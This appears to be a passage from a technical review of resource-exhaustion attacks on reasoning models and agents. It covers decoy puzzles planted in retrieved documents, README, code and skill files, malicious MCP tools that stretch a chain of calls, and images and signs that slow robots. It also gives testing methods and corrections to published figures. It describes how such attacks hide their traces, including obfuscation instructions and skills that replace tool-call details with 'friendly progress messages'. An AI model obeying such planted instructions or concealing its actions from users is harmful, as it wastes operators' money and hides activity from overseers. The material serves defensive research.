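|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 18.1× | 6.2× | 12.0× |
| o1-mini | 2.9× | 16.8× | 7.5× |
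| DeepSeek-R1 | 11.4× | 4.4× | 10.5× |

Both versions label these results "Manual Injection", but their text describes the decoys as generated by ICL-Genetic, and o1's 18.1 matches that method's result.

Decoys tuned on o1 worked slightly better on DeepSeek-R1, a different company's model, than decoys tuned on DeepSeek-R1 itself (12.0 versus 10.5), though with so few questions the difference means little. Decoys tuned on o1-mini, a smaller and cheaper relative of o1, worked much less well on o1 (2.9).

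An operator who tested o1-tuned decoys on o1-mini to save money would have measured about a third of their effect on o1, so tests should use the production model.

### Whether the model mistakes the attacker for the user

Kumar and colleagues suggest that reasoning models solve decoy tasks because they are trained to solve problems and follow instructions wherever these appear, unless a safety rule prevents it. On this account, a model could correctly identify the puzzle as coming from a web page and still solve it.

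Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) explain prompt injection in general differently. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, they argue that models work out who is speaking mainly from how a text sounds, and largely disregard the labels that mark it as, say, a user's message or the output of a web-browsing tool.

To test this, they trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. They wrapped the same ordinary web text in each of five role labels, so that the probes could learn only the effect of the labels. They then labelled real users' messages as tool output. Across four models, the probes still gave an average probability of 76–88% that the text came from a user, and never more than 20% that it came from a tool.

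They also linked this confusion to successful attacks. They placed the same command, to send a secret file to an outside server, in web pages with 212 different introductions, some of which stated that the text came from the user. In 1,000 attempts, the attack succeeded 2% of the time when the probes scored the command as least user-like and 70% of the time when they scored it as most user-like. The pattern held after they controlled for the role each introduction gave the text.

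Decoys may get through partly because models misjudge who is speaking. Ye and colleagues argue that models resist many injections only because they recognise familiar attacks, such as requests for secret files. A maths puzzle with a festive pretext doesn't resemble those attacks, so a model that makes this mistake would have little reason to refuse it.

Role confusion can explain at most part of why models solve decoy tasks. It fits a context-agnostic decoy, which gives the model an order, better than a context-aware one, which makes a false claim about the document's subject. A model could correctly identify that claim as part of the document and still do the calculation because the claim makes it appear necessary for the answer.

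A DeepSeek-R1 trace published by Kumar and colleagues contains evidence for both accounts. The question was which animal first landed on the moon, and the decoy raised the reasoning from 2,228 to 8,717 tokens. DeepSeek-R1 first attributed the planted instruction to the user, then wrote that it came from the context, and soon afterwards wrote that the user wanted the calculation too. It still worked on the puzzle after identifying the source correctly, at least in writing.

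Ye and colleagues did not test decoy tasks, and they probed only models with 20 to 120 billion parameters. Researchers could connect the two lines of work by giving an open-weight reasoning model the same puzzle, varying only the sentence that introduces it, and measuring both the probes' score for how user-like the instruction is and the number of reasoning tokens that follow. The token count should rise with the probe's score if role confusion drives the attack, but the introduction should make little difference if the model solves whatever problem it finds.

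## Measuring the extra reasoning and what tests have found

An operator can test how decoys affect an application by asking the same questions with clean documents and with documents that contain a decoy, then comparing the results. The published tests of OverThink work this way. Reasoning models vary so much from run to run that a small test can give a badly wrong result.

### Setting up a test

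1. Choose questions that users really ask, along with the documents the application would retrieve for them.
2. Copy each document and insert a decoy, changing nothing else.
3. Set the model version, reasoning effort and output limit explicitly, and use the same settings for both versions.
4. Run each question several times with each version. Mix the clean and altered requests, so that a slow hour at the provider affects both.
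5. For each run, record the reasoning tokens, the time to the complete answer, whether the answer is correct, and its contextual correctness.
6. Compare the two versions question by question.

Pairing the documents matters because some questions need much more reasoning than others. If the clean and altered sets contained different questions, a difference in difficulty could look like an effect of the decoy.

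Default settings are risky in a test because they differ between models. *The Price of Thinking* (2026) found that omitting a setting can have different effects even on two models from the same provider. With Claude Sonnet 5, a request that specified neither effort nor thinking got high effort and adaptive thinking. If an operator relies on defaults, results may therefore change after a model upgrade for reasons unrelated to decoys.

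Token counts should come from the provider's usage record and include total output tokens as well as reasoning tokens. In tests by Liu and colleagues, who developed ReasoningBomb, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 9,591 output tokens on problems from the AIME, an American school mathematics contest, but only 2,375 were counted as reasoning. A written answer to such a problem rarely needs 7,000 tokens, so the reasoning count may cover the summary of the trace, not the full trace. Total output is the safer measure because the operator pays for all of it.

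Correctness and contextual correctness need separate scores because a correct answer can still mention the puzzle, and an answer that stays on the subject can be wrong. Kumar and colleagues had a language model assign both scores, then checked them by hand and corrected errors. A planted word such as "true" can go unnoticed in this scoring, but an operator who wrote the decoy knows which word to look for.

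Kumar and colleagues give token counts for their largest test but no response times. Token counts indicate delay reasonably well when the model generates text at a steady speed, but they leave out time spent in queues and on retries. Liu and colleagues timed seven increasingly strong attack prompts on their own server, and the responses took from 23 to 191 seconds. They also simulated a server that handles one request at a time. When ReasoningBomb prompts made up 1% of the requests, they used 20.7% of the computing time.

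A test should also run documents containing decoys through the application's own retrieval system. Kumar and colleagues put decoys directly into the documents supplied with each question, so every attacked request contained one. A retrieval system that selects passages might leave the decoy out, or include the puzzle without the instruction to solve it.

### Why one run is not enough

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Price Reversal Phenomenon*, sent each of 60 AIME problems to three models six times, with identical prompts. GPT-5 Mini used up to 9.7 times as many reasoning tokens in one run as in another run of the same problem. The largest gap was 2.9-fold for GPT-5.2 and 2.0-fold for Gemini 3 Flash. These differences arose without any attack, so a tester who compared one clean request with one altered request could measure a large amplification factor even if the decoy had no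 effect.

The number of runs needed depends on how much the model varies and how small a difference the tester wants to detect. Let c be the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean, and let d be the difference as a proportion of the mean. A common rule of thumb for an 80% chance of detecting the difference is:

n ≈ 16(c/d)² runs of each version

Chen and colleagues found an average c of 0.38 for GPT-5 Mini and 0.13 for Gemini 3 Flash. To detect a 20% difference on one question, a tester would need about 58 runs of each version with GPT-5 Mini but only about 7 with Gemini 3 Flash. A decoy that multiplies the reasoning by six should be obvious after a few runs. More runs are needed to compare two similar decoys or to check whether a defence has made a modest difference.

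A decoy can also make the length of a model's reasoning more variable, because the model may solve the decoy in one run and ignore it in the next. Liu and colleagues ran each prompt three times and reported half the gap between the longest and shortest runs. With OverThink decoys, Qwen3-32B averaged 2,437 reasoning tokens, and half the gap averaged 2,255. Two runs of about 930 tokens and one of about 5,440 would produce these figures. If the model solved the decoy in a third of runs, with these lengths, c would be about 0.87, and detecting a 20% difference would take about 300 runs of each version.

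It helps to record how often the model takes up the decoy as well as the average number of tokens, because the same average can affect users differently. A model that always uses 4,000 tokens has the same average, and the same bill, as one that uses almost none in half its runs and 8,000 in the others. With the second model, half the users wait twice as long and the others notice no delay. Where the reasoning traces are hidden, a simple way to estimate how often the model takes up the decoy is to count the runs that are longer than every clean run of the same question.

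Repeated runs of the same question can't replace additional questions. *The Price of Thinking* treats repeated calls as evidence about how a model behaves on one problem, not as additional independent problems, so fifty questions run ten times each would still count as fifty problems.

### Results for nine models

In the 2026 revision, the largest test by Kumar and colleagues used a context-agnostic decoy built around a Markov decision process. They tested nine models on 100 questions from FreshQA, 100 from SQuAD and 150 from MuSR, a set of invented stories that require several steps of inference. MuSR has three tasks: identifying a murderer, locating an object from what several characters have observed, and assigning people to jobs. The accuracy figures move in steps of two percentage points, so each task probably had 50 questions.

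The table shows the average number of reasoning tokens under attack, with the reported amplification factor in brackets.

| Model | FreshQA | SQuAD | Murder mysteries | Object placement | Team allocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 7,150 (13×) | 7,440 (46×) | 7,710 (6×) | 7,320 (10×) | 7,540 (6×) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3,190 (6×) | 4,450 (20×) | 710 (2×) | 630 (2×) | 600 (1×) |
| o3-mini | 2,180 (4×) | 4,900 (35×) | 4,920 (8×) | 4,370 (6×) | 4,430 (5×) |
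| o4-mini | 3,680 (9×) | 3,310 (36×) | 3,710 (10×) | 3,530 (12×) | 3,720 (5×) |
| GPT-5 | 3,610 (6×) | 2,940 (20×) | 5,770 (6×) | 4,280 (7×) | 6,180 (5×) |
| Gemini 2.5 | 5,820 (13×) | 6,120 (39×) | 5,680 (5×) | 5,520 (6×) | 6,550 (3×) |
| Claude 3.7 | 1,710 (5×) | 2,870 (20×) | 1,810 (3×) | 1,890 (3×) | 1,890 (3×) |
| Grok | 10,590 (11×) | 11,730 (27×) | 10,900 (11×) | 11,330 (8×) | 11,130 (7×) |
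| Mistral | 3,600 (3×) | 3,490 (13×) | 3,980 (5×) | 4,000 (3×) | 3,090 (3×) |

Average reasoning length rose in every case, but by very different amounts. On the MuSR stories, the decoy added an average of only 160 to 330 tokens to DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. The model may have solved the decoy in a few runs, or noticed it in every run without solving it.

Several entries in the revision look wrong. It lists o4-mini's clean average as 100 tokens on FreshQA and 390 on SQuAD, but the reported factors of 9 and 36 make sense only if these two averages are swapped. Claude 3.7 has identical token counts for object placement and team allocation, including input length, so one set was probably copied from the other. DeepSeek-R1's answers to clean FreshQA questions are listed as averaging 7,680 tokens, which is also the length of its input under attack, while its answers under attack are listed as averaging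 60.

Grok's results may not be comparable with those of the other models. On the murder mysteries, the attack added about 4,660 tokens to Grok's input, compared with about 340 for the others. The decoy alone can't account for that many tokens, so Grok may have made extra calls or received other text, which could also have affected its reasoning.

### What the 46-fold figure measures

The revision's headline figure of 46×, from o1 on SQuAD, is so high mainly because the questions are easy. If a question normally takes b reasoning tokens and the decoy adds d, the amplification factor is:

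A = (b + d) / b = 1 + d/b

If the decoy always added 6,600 tokens to o1's reasoning, the formula would predict factors of about 42 on SQuAD (b = 160), 10 on object placement (b = 720) and 6 on murder mysteries (b = 1,300). The reported factors are 46, 10 and 6, so the decoy added nearly the same number of tokens each time.

The token counts behind the 46× figure match those in the February 2025 version, so the figure describes a model that OpenAI released in 2024.

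The decoy also adds a nearly fixed number of tokens for o4-mini, between 3,000 and 3,300 on every set of questions once the model's two baselines are swapped back. The increase varied more for GPT-5, at about 2,800 tokens on SQuAD and 5,000 on team allocation. GPT-5 may have attempted the decoy more often when the original question already called for careful reasoning, but average token counts can't confirm this.

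To estimate token use under attack, an operator should add the extra tokens reported in these tests to the application's own average on clean inputs, rather than multiply that average by a published factor.

### What happened to the answers

Under the attack, the nine models lost an average of about one percentage point of accuracy on FreshQA and SQuAD. On the murder mysteries, accuracy fell for eight of the nine models, and the average dropped from 68.9% to 63.3%. Kumar and colleagues' conclusion that the attack maintains accuracy across all models and datasets is roughly true for the first two datasets but less true for the murder mysteries.

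Across all 45 combinations of model and question set, accuracy fell in 30, rose in 9 and stayed the same in 6. Some of the falls were large:

| Model and questions | Clean | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7, murder mysteries | 80% | 66% |
| o3-mini, murder mysteries | 60% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5, team allocation | 72% | 62% |
| Grok, SQuAD | 100% | 90% |

DeepSeek-R1's score on object placement rose the most, from 36% to 46%. With 50 questions, ten points is only five answers, so any single MuSR change could be chance. The overall pattern is less likely to be chance, but the models presumably answered the same questions, so their results are not fully independent.

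The type of question may explain why accuracy fell most on the MuSR murder mysteries. Kumar and colleagues point out that many answers in FreshQA and SQuAD may already be in the models' training data, so a model can answer correctly without using the document. It can't do that with an invented story. The MuSR results are therefore more relevant to operators whose users ask about private documents, and a test built on well-known facts will probably understate the harm.

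Total accuracy can also hide changes in individual answers. o1's accuracy on the murder mysteries fell from 74% to 72%, which could mean that one answer changed from right to wrong, or that ten did and nine others changed from wrong to right. OverThink's formal goal requires the answer to stay similar, so a tester should count the answers that changed in each direction.

Contextual correctness held up better. Five of the nine models scored 100% on every set of questions. DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest score, 93% on the murder mysteries, which could mean that seven of its 50 answers mixed in material from the decoy. This was a poor result for the attacker because DeepSeek-R1 did little extra reasoning and sometimes exposed the attack to the user.

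### Whether newer models are more vulnerable

Kumar and colleagues argue in the 2026 revision that models have become more vulnerable over time, because successive models use more reasoning tokens under attack. OpenAI's figure rose from 2,180 for o3-mini, released in January 2025, to 3,610 for GPT-5, released that August. Anthropic's rose from 1,710 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 3,900 for Fable 5, released in June 2026. The revision correctly reports Anthropic's increase as 2.3-fold, but it gives OpenAI's as 1.3-fold when it is about 1.7-fold.

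For the three models that were also in the large test, the figures match that test's FreshQA results. Among the other question sets, GPT-5 used 40% fewer tokens than o3-mini on SQuAD and slightly fewer on object placement, but more on murder mysteries and team allocation.

The choice of starting point matters even more. OpenAI released o1 shortly before o3-mini, and GPT-5 used fewer tokens under attack than o1 on all five sets. That is arguably the better comparison, since o1 and GPT-5 were both flagship models and o3-mini was smaller and cheaper. Similarly, of the two small models, o4-mini used fewer tokens than o3-mini on four sets and more on FreshQA.

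It's also unclear whether models should be compared by their total tokens under attack or by the factor of increase over clean documents. The choice makes no difference when comparing o3-mini and GPT-5 on FreshQA, because both used about 560 tokens on clean documents. It could matter for Claude. Claude 3.7 used 340 tokens on clean FreshQA documents, so its factor was about 5. Fable 5 would have the same factor if its clean average were about 780 tokens, and a lower one if that average were higher.

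The number of added tokens is the better measure of cost, but the ratio is more useful for detection because a request that uses 40 times its usual number of tokens is easier to spot than one that uses three times as many. Neither measures how easily an attacker can distract a model. One model might solve each decoy in 2,000 tokens, while another might use 3,000 tokens before ignoring it. To compare how easily the two are distracted, a tester would need to know how often each one solves the decoy.

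The results show that GPT-5 and Fable 5 can still waste thousands of tokens on a decoy, but two models from each company are too few to establish a trend. Fable 5 is the newest model in the revision's tests with text documents. The revision's smaller tests with images and coding agents include Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K2.6. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.1 and 5.2, so operators using those models should run their own tests.

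### Retests by other groups

Zhu and colleagues, who developed ExtendAttack, report that OpenAI's o3 recognises and dismisses fixed decoys, while other models lose accuracy. Neither outcome meets OverThink's formal goal. The o3 result also suggests that an attack that works on o3-mini and o4-mini won't necessarily work on a larger model from the same family.

Liu and colleagues retested OverThink more broadly as a baseline for ReasoningBomb. They used the official code for OverThink's context-agnostic version and ran each prompt three times on eight reasoning models. The table gives the average number of reasoning tokens. The ± figures are half the gap between the longest and shortest runs of a prompt, averaged over all prompts. The last column is for ReasoningBomb prompts of up to 256 tokens.

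| Model | Ordinary factual questions | OverThink decoys | ReasoningBomb |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 534 | 867 ± 470 | 20,127 |
| MiniMax-M2 | 685 | 28,887 ± 3,429 | 27,315 |
| Nemotron-3 Nano | 4,324 | 6,806 ± 5,662 | 28,393 |
| Qwen3-30B | 955 | 9,551 ± 4,946 | 21,387 |
| Qwen3-32B | 1,201 | 2,437 ± 2,255 | 22,725 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 162 | 2,842 ± 690 | 6,933 |
| GPT-5 | 1,209 | 11,228 ± 5,273 | 6,671 |
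| Gemini 3 Pro | 704 | 5,282 ± 1,279 | 20,555 |

OverThink's decoys triggered an average of 8,487 reasoning tokens across the eight models, less than half of ReasoningBomb's 19,263. They had little effect on DeepSeek-R1 and a huge effect on MiniMax-M2. On MiniMax-M2 and GPT-5, they beat ReasoningBomb at all three prompt lengths that Liu and colleagues tried. Two ordinary language models in the same test, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2, wrote only 100 and 58 tokens in total, so they can hardly have worked on the decoys.

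The ordinary questions are a separate set, not clean versions of the attacked documents, so dividing one column by another doesn't give a true amplification factor. The results for commercial models are also less certain, because Liu and colleagues tested them on only a tenth of the prompts in their larger sets. The smaller sample, and perhaps a difference in the decoys, may partly explain why GPT-5 used 11,228 tokens in their test but 2,940 to 6,180 in the large test by Kumar and colleagues.

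Liu and colleagues also delivered the text differently, sending each complete prompt as the user's message, so the instruction to solve the puzzle came from the user. Their results therefore don't show how the models would treat the same text if an application labelled it as a retrieved page.

ReasoningBomb also defines amplification differently, as output tokens divided by input tokens. By this measure, OverThink's prompts, which averaged 1,355 tokens, score 5.85×, while ReasoningBomb's shortest prompts score 287×. The measure makes sense for attackers who submit their own prompts and want each one to be short, but it is of little use for planted decoys, because the victim's application supplies the document and pays to process it.

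### OverThink's comparison with ReasoningBomb

Kumar and colleagues made the opposite comparison in the 2026 revision, using o1 and FreshQA. OverThink raised the average number of reasoning tokens from 920 to 13,500, or 14.6×. ReasoningBomb raised it to 1,100. They report this as 1.12×, but those numbers give about 1.2×. They also report 1.2× for CatAttack, which adds short distracting phrases to a question, but its 1,610 tokens would be 1.75×.

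This comparison puts ReasoningBomb at a disadvantage. Its prompts are designed to be the user's entire request, but in the FreshQA test the model also had a factual question to answer and could treat the puzzle as a distraction. OverThink's decoys also come with an obfuscation instruction, which ReasoningBomb's prompts were not designed to include.

The test may also have used only five questions, because every accuracy score is a multiple of 20%, although Kumar and colleagues say they used 50 samples for baseline comparisons. The decoy was probably a stronger, optimised one, because OverThink's 13,500 tokens are nearly twice o1's average in the large FreshQA test.

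A fairer test would put ReasoningBomb's puzzles inside OverThink's obfuscation instruction and plant both kinds of decoy in the same documents. Any remaining difference would come from the puzzles. Researchers could also send each puzzle alone as a user prompt to see which kind takes more reasoning.

### Planting contradictions instead of puzzles

Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *CODE*, tested an attack that plants a self-contradictory passage in retrieved documents. The attack needs neither a puzzle nor an instruction to solve one. The passage might state that exactly two of three claims are true while its evidence supports only one. The model then spends tokens trying to reconcile the statement with the evidence.

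The tests used 200 questions each from HotpotQA and MuSiQue, two question sets that require combining several facts. Across five commercial models, reasoning tokens rose by a factor of 5.32 to 24.72. GPT-5.1 went from 447 to 3,376 tokens on HotpotQA. These factors aren't directly comparable with those for a context-agnostic decoy, because this attack generates a separate passage for each question and revises its style using token counts from the target model.

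For the attack to work, the system also has to retrieve the attacker's passage. Zhang and colleagues criticise earlier prompt injection attacks on reasoning models for not connecting retrieval with reasoning, and their method discards or rewrites passages that are not similar enough to the question. This makes their test closer to a real application than one that puts the decoy in every request.

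Accuracy rose in all ten combinations of model and question set, probably because the planted passages contain facts relevant to the questions. DeepSeek-R1 improved from 35% to 69% on MuSiQue, so at least a third of its answers changed. Users would be unlikely to complain about more accurate answers, but changing this many does not meet OverThink's formal goal of keeping answers similar.

The measured increase also depends heavily on the method of averaging. GPT-5.1's factor on HotpotQA is 7.55 when calculated from average token counts, but 13.2 when calculated for each question and then averaged. Suppose one question goes from 100 to 4,000 tokens and another from 2,000 to 6,000. Their individual factors are 40 and 3, which average 21.5, but the total rises from 2,100 to 10,000, a factor of 4.8. The factor based on totals is better for estimating a bill, because the average of individual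 factors gives a question that normally uses few tokens as much weight as one that uses many.

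## Decoys in images, code repositories and agent skill files

Most of the OverThink tests put the decoy in an article that the model reads once before it answers. A coding agent works in a loop, reading files, writing code, running commands and checking the results. A decoy can therefore make it reason for longer, write extra files and call extra tools. An image can lengthen a model's reasoning even if it contains no instructions.

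### README, code and skill files

A README is a text file that introduces a software project, and coding agents often read it to learn how the project works. A skill file gives an agent instructions for a particular kind of job, such as handling PDFs. According to Agent Skills' *What are skills*, a skill is a folder containing a SKILL.md file, sometimes with scripts and reference material. The agent loads only the skill's name and description at startup and reads the full instructions when a task matches. According to Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills*, the names and descriptions go into the system prompt, so whoever writes a skill gets at least a line of text into a part of the input that is trusted.

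Many users install skills written by strangers. Yang et al. (2026), in *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents*, put the number of publicly shared skills in the tens of thousands. They cite a study that checked 98,380 skills and confirmed 157 as malicious, about one in 630. A skill that contains only a puzzle could easily pass a check for harmful behaviour.

For the 2026 revision, Kumar and colleagues built 90 clean and 90 altered samples, each set split equally among README files, code and skill files. Most of the tasks asked for a small Python application, such as a blackjack game, and each task came with three unit tests to check whether the resulting code worked. The researchers optimised one decoy on a substitute model and document, then used it in all the altered samples.

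The obfuscation instruction also changed. The agent had to alter a minor detail of the finished product, such as its colours or a shape, based on the decoy's solution, rather than slip a word into the answer.

| Agent and model | Location of decoy | Reasoning tokens | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | None | 186 | 2,657 |
| | README | 729 (3.9×) | 8,955 |
| | Code | 752 (4.0×) | 7,471 |
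| | Skill file | 795 (4.3×) | 9,929 |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | None | 225 | 2,495 |
| | README | 319 (1.4×) | 6,464 |
| | Code | 253 (1.1×) | 5,314 |
| | Skill file | 622 (2.8×) | 10,545 |
| OpenCode, Kimi K2.6 | None | 722 | 182 |
| | README | 8,716 (12.1×) | 403 |
| | Code | 7,269 (10.1×) | 1,398 |
| | Skill file | 9,175 (12.7×) | 389 |

Skill files produced the largest increase in every agent. Agents are meant to follow the instructions in a skill file, so an order to solve a puzzle is less out of place there than in a README. The difference was clearest in Claude Code and small in Codex. Each agent ran a different model, so the test can't separate the effect of the agent's software from the model's.

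The code passed every unit test, with and without the decoy. With only 30 tasks of each type, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 10%. A test of a game's rules would also be unlikely to detect a change in its colours.

Kumar and colleagues report a largest increase of 17× in their abstract but 12.7× in their introduction, table and conclusion. The token counts support 12.7×. In their blackjack example, the count rose from 215 to 9,693 tokens, a factor of 45, but that is a single case.

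### Why total output matters

Counting only reasoning tokens can badly understate the extra work, because agents sometimes write a script to solve the decoy, and the script counts as ordinary output. In the blackjack trace, the model writes that a script will be "much more reliable than trying to do it by hand". When the decoy was in a code file, Claude Code used only 28 more reasoning tokens than usual but about 2,800 more output tokens.

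The output column is hard to compare across agents. OpenCode's clean runs average 722 reasoning tokens and 182 output tokens, so its output count can't include reasoning. It probably leaves out the files the agent wrote as well, since 182 tokens are too few for a working blackjack game. The other two agents' output counts may or may not include reasoning.

Even so, the agents look much more alike in total tokens. A decoy in a skill file added about 7,300 output tokens in Codex and 8,000 in Claude Code. In OpenCode it added about 8,700 tokens of reasoning and output combined. Kumar and colleagues conclude that Claude Code is more robust on average. It wasted fewer tokens than the others on README and code files, but not on skill files.

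A script can also reveal the attack. A developer reviewing the agent's changes might wonder why a blackjack game came with a program for Markov decision processes. But the agent may delete the program before the review, so operators who test for decoys should record the files each run creates, along with the token counts.

### Skills that add work without a puzzle

An attacker who controls a skill can make a model do extra work without a decoy task. In *SkillBloat*, Zheng and Chen (2026) used a language model to rewrite whole skill files to call for extra analysis, repeated checks and longer reports. These steps can pass for ordinary quality control, so an auditor searching for out-of-place puzzles would miss them.

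Zheng and Chen took 50 real skills, each with one task, and tried 15 kinds of added work on every skill. They then used feedback from earlier runs to produce five more variations of the most expensive version. Across four combinations of agent and model, the most expensive version of each skill used an average of 5.4 to 10.1 times as many total tokens, including input, and the largest single increase was 76-fold. With GPT-5.5 in Codex, the cost of one very simple task rose from $0.21 to $5.41.

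Agents completed 80–92% of the tasks with these versions and 76–94% with the original skills. The averages probably overstate the effect of a typical attack, because Zheng and Chen ran each version once and kept the highest result, which favours lucky runs. The medians were lower, between 4.0 and 6.1.

They also compared two models in each agent, which the OverThink test did not do. The stronger model wasted less in both agents. Its average factor was 5.4 in Claude Code, compared with 9.3 for the weaker model, and 6.0 in Codex, compared with 10.1.

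### Tools that prolong a chain of calls

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Max Tokens*, moved the extra work from the reasoning to the agent's use of tools. Their attacker controls a tool that the agent reaches through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to outside software. The attack works as follows:

1. The tool's documentation requires two extra inputs with each call: a step number and a complete list of numbers.
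2. If the list is correct, the tool reports that the job is in progress and requests the next step.
3. If the agent shortens the list, the tool makes it repeat the step.
4. After the last step, the tool returns the result that the user needed.

An OverThink decoy lengthens the reasoning within a single response, so that response's token limit also caps the output. A chain of n calls, each limited to M tokens, can produce up to nM tokens. Zhou and colleagues set M at 16,384, and their attack produced averages of 57,000 to 90,000 output tokens per request.

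Copying out numbers takes no reasoning, so the attack also affects ordinary language models. Llama 3.3, which is not a reasoning model, averaged 260 output tokens on one set of tasks without an attack, 389 with an OverThink decoy and 81,830 with the malicious tool. An operator who monitored only reasoning tokens would miss this increase.

The table shows four of the twelve combinations of model and task set. The last column gives the share of runs in which the agent both went through the long chain and completed the task.

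| Model and task set | Clean output tokens | Under attack | Factor | Clean success | Success under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large, BFCL | 87 | 57,255 | 658× | 83.8% | 78.2% |
| Llama-DeepSeek-70B, BFCL | 157 | 68,464 | 436× | 95.4% | 76.3% |
| Llama 3.3, ToolBench | 260 | 81,830 | 315× | 98.1% | 96.2% |
| Seed-32B, ToolBench | 1,298 | 85,037 | 66× | 90.4% | 84.3% |

The headline figure of 658× comes from the model with the shortest clean output, 87 tokens. Seed-32B had the smallest factor of the twelve combinations, yet it wrote about 28,000 more tokens under attack than Mistral Large. The models usually completed the task, but Llama-DeepSeek-70B's success rate fell by 19 percentage points.

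The attack also roughly halved the speed of other requests on the same server, while OverThink decoys had little effect on that speed. The models that Zhou and colleagues used to look for suspicious behaviour often flagged the OverThink decoys but flagged the tool attack less than 3% of the time. The researchers suggest that the long lists were rarely flagged because they looked like a necessary part of using the tool.

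These tests used a simulated agent and tools that returned placeholder results. In *Clawdrain*, Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026) tried much the same procedure in OpenClaw, a personal AI agent, with working tools and paid access to three commercial models. They packaged it as a skill with a companion script. Input tokens rose by a factor of 2.7 to 16.4.

The models avoided most of the writing. At the highest setting, the skill required five lists of 2,000 numbers, which would take more than 10,000 tokens to write out. Gemini 2.5 Pro produced only 1,273 output tokens because it switched to a script that generated the lists.

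The cost still rose, because the model reprocesses the growing conversation at each step. Gemini's input went from 13,337 to 218,697 tokens, and the price of the request rose from about 2 cents to 29 cents. At the same setting, Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost about $1.01, compared with 19 cents normally, and failed to return the expected result.

These factors aren't directly comparable with 658×, because a normal OpenClaw request already used 13,000 to 61,000 input tokens. The results suggest that OverThink, which reports no input tokens for its coding tests, may miss much of the extra token use a decoy causes in an agent.

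The skill that Dong and colleagues built told the agent to display friendly progress messages instead of details of the tool calls. A chat window might still show the repeated calls, but with a scheduled job the user might see nothing until someone checked the logs or the bill.

### Is a distracting picture a decoy task?

Kumar and colleagues also tested 15 pairs of images of everyday things such as apples, cats and cars. Each pair had a plain image and one with what they call decoy visuals. An apple might appear with botanical labels or next to oranges, and a cat might be shown in an abstract style or with facts in Swahili. The questions were simple, such as "What should I know about apples?"

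| Model | Reasoning tokens, plain image | Reasoning tokens, altered image | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 1,400 | 3,800 | 2.7× |
| GPT-5 | 900 | 2,000 | 2.2× |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1,200 | 1,800 | 1.5× |

The altered images added between 600 and 2,400 tokens, fewer than most of the text decoys did. In the published apple examples, reasoning rose from 576 tokens for the plain image to between 1,024 and 1,664 for the altered ones.

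Most of these images don't contain a decoy task in the usual sense, because they add no unrelated problem. A labelled diagram of an apple is relevant to someone who asks what they should know about apples, so the extra time a model spends reading it may just be part of answering the question. Some images, such as those that add a plot to interpret or a prompt to describe a flower, come closer to a decoy.

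The answers changed too. One included a fact about apple varieties taken from the altered image, and another opened with "Love the space-cat vibe". OverThink's formal goal rules out visible traces like these. The answers to altered images scored 0.82 or 0.83 on BERTScore, a measure of similarity in meaning where 1 is a perfect match. Kumar and colleagues don't report a score for two answers to the same plain image, so it's unclear how much of the difference came from the alterations.

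A better test would include a third image, such as a genuine educational poster with as much text and detail as the altered one. If the poster lengthened the reasoning as much, the experiment would have measured the effect of a complicated picture rather than an attack. An operator who accepts uploaded images has to plan for the extra computation in either case.

### Signs that slow robots

In a robot, a long response matters mainly because it delays the next action. *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems*, published in July 2026, tested text that an attacker could place in view of a robot's camera. The robot's model takes both images and text and is instructed to give a driving decision in one sentence. The attacker can't change those instructions or see inside the model.

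The researchers started with short texts that seemed likely to provoke reasoning, such as calculations, moral dilemmas and requests for an algorithm. They measured how much each one lengthened a model's response, then used a genetic algorithm to combine parts of the most effective texts. To save time, they scored most combinations using only the first 32 tokens of the response, where words such as "ethical" and "pseudocode" tended to predict a long answer. This score had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the full response time.

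One of the resulting texts presents a choice between saving a child and avoiding a collision, along with a request for a braking algorithm. In one response, the model writes that "the image doesn't show a child" but keeps deliberating.

The researchers added the four best texts to 3,000 road photographs not used in the search, and tested three models on the results. Average response times rose by factors of 1.15 to 6.96, depending on the text and the model. In the slowest 5% of cases, the added delay was at least 30 seconds for Kimi-VL, 37 seconds for Gemma 3 and 70 seconds for Qwen3-VL.

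They also printed a text on A3 paper and put it about 1.9 metres from a camera mounted on a robotic vehicle. Response times rose by a factor of 4.7 for Kimi-VL and about 2 for the other two models. The text therefore still slowed the models after being printed and photographed, but the test used a static office scene and repeated each measurement three times. It did not cover a moving robot, poor light or a distant sign.

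These models were slow even without an attack. One response took 8.2 seconds with harmless random text in the picture and 47.7 seconds with optimised text. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers more than 100 metres in 8.2 seconds, so a safe vehicle could not rely on such a model for emergency braking. The added delay is a more realistic concern for less urgent decisions, such as a delivery robot choosing its route.

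The attack also has a looser goal than OverThink's, because the researchers counted a slower response as a success whether or not the driving decision changed. Like context-aware decoys, their texts fit the setting. They are about driving, so they are harder to dismiss as irrelevant than a Sudoku on a road sign would be.

OverThink's own prompts worked poorly as text in an image. On 100 photographs, the four prompts increased the response times of Kimi-VL and Qwen3-VL by at most 12%, although they made Gemma 3 between 2.4 and 3.8 times as slow. On the same photographs, one of the optimised driving texts made the three models 4.5, 3.5 and 16.8 times as slow, respectively. Gemma 3 was the model used in the search, and its figure of 16.8 is more than twice any of its averages on the full set of 3,000, so the smaller sample may explain much of the difference.

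The models may have been unable to read a long list of states and rewards in a small part of the picture, or they may have read it and ignored it. Asking each model to transcribe the text would help show which happened. If the models couldn't read it, a larger sign or a sharper camera could make the same puzzles effective.

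## Filtering, paraphrasing and scanning documents before the model reads them

An operator can inspect or rewrite outside text before passing it to the reasoning model. A defence that works at this stage prevents all the extra reasoning a decoy would cause, because the model has not yet started. Kumar and colleagues tested scanners, filtering and paraphrasing, and each failed in at least one test.

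### Why scanners for harmful content miss a decoy

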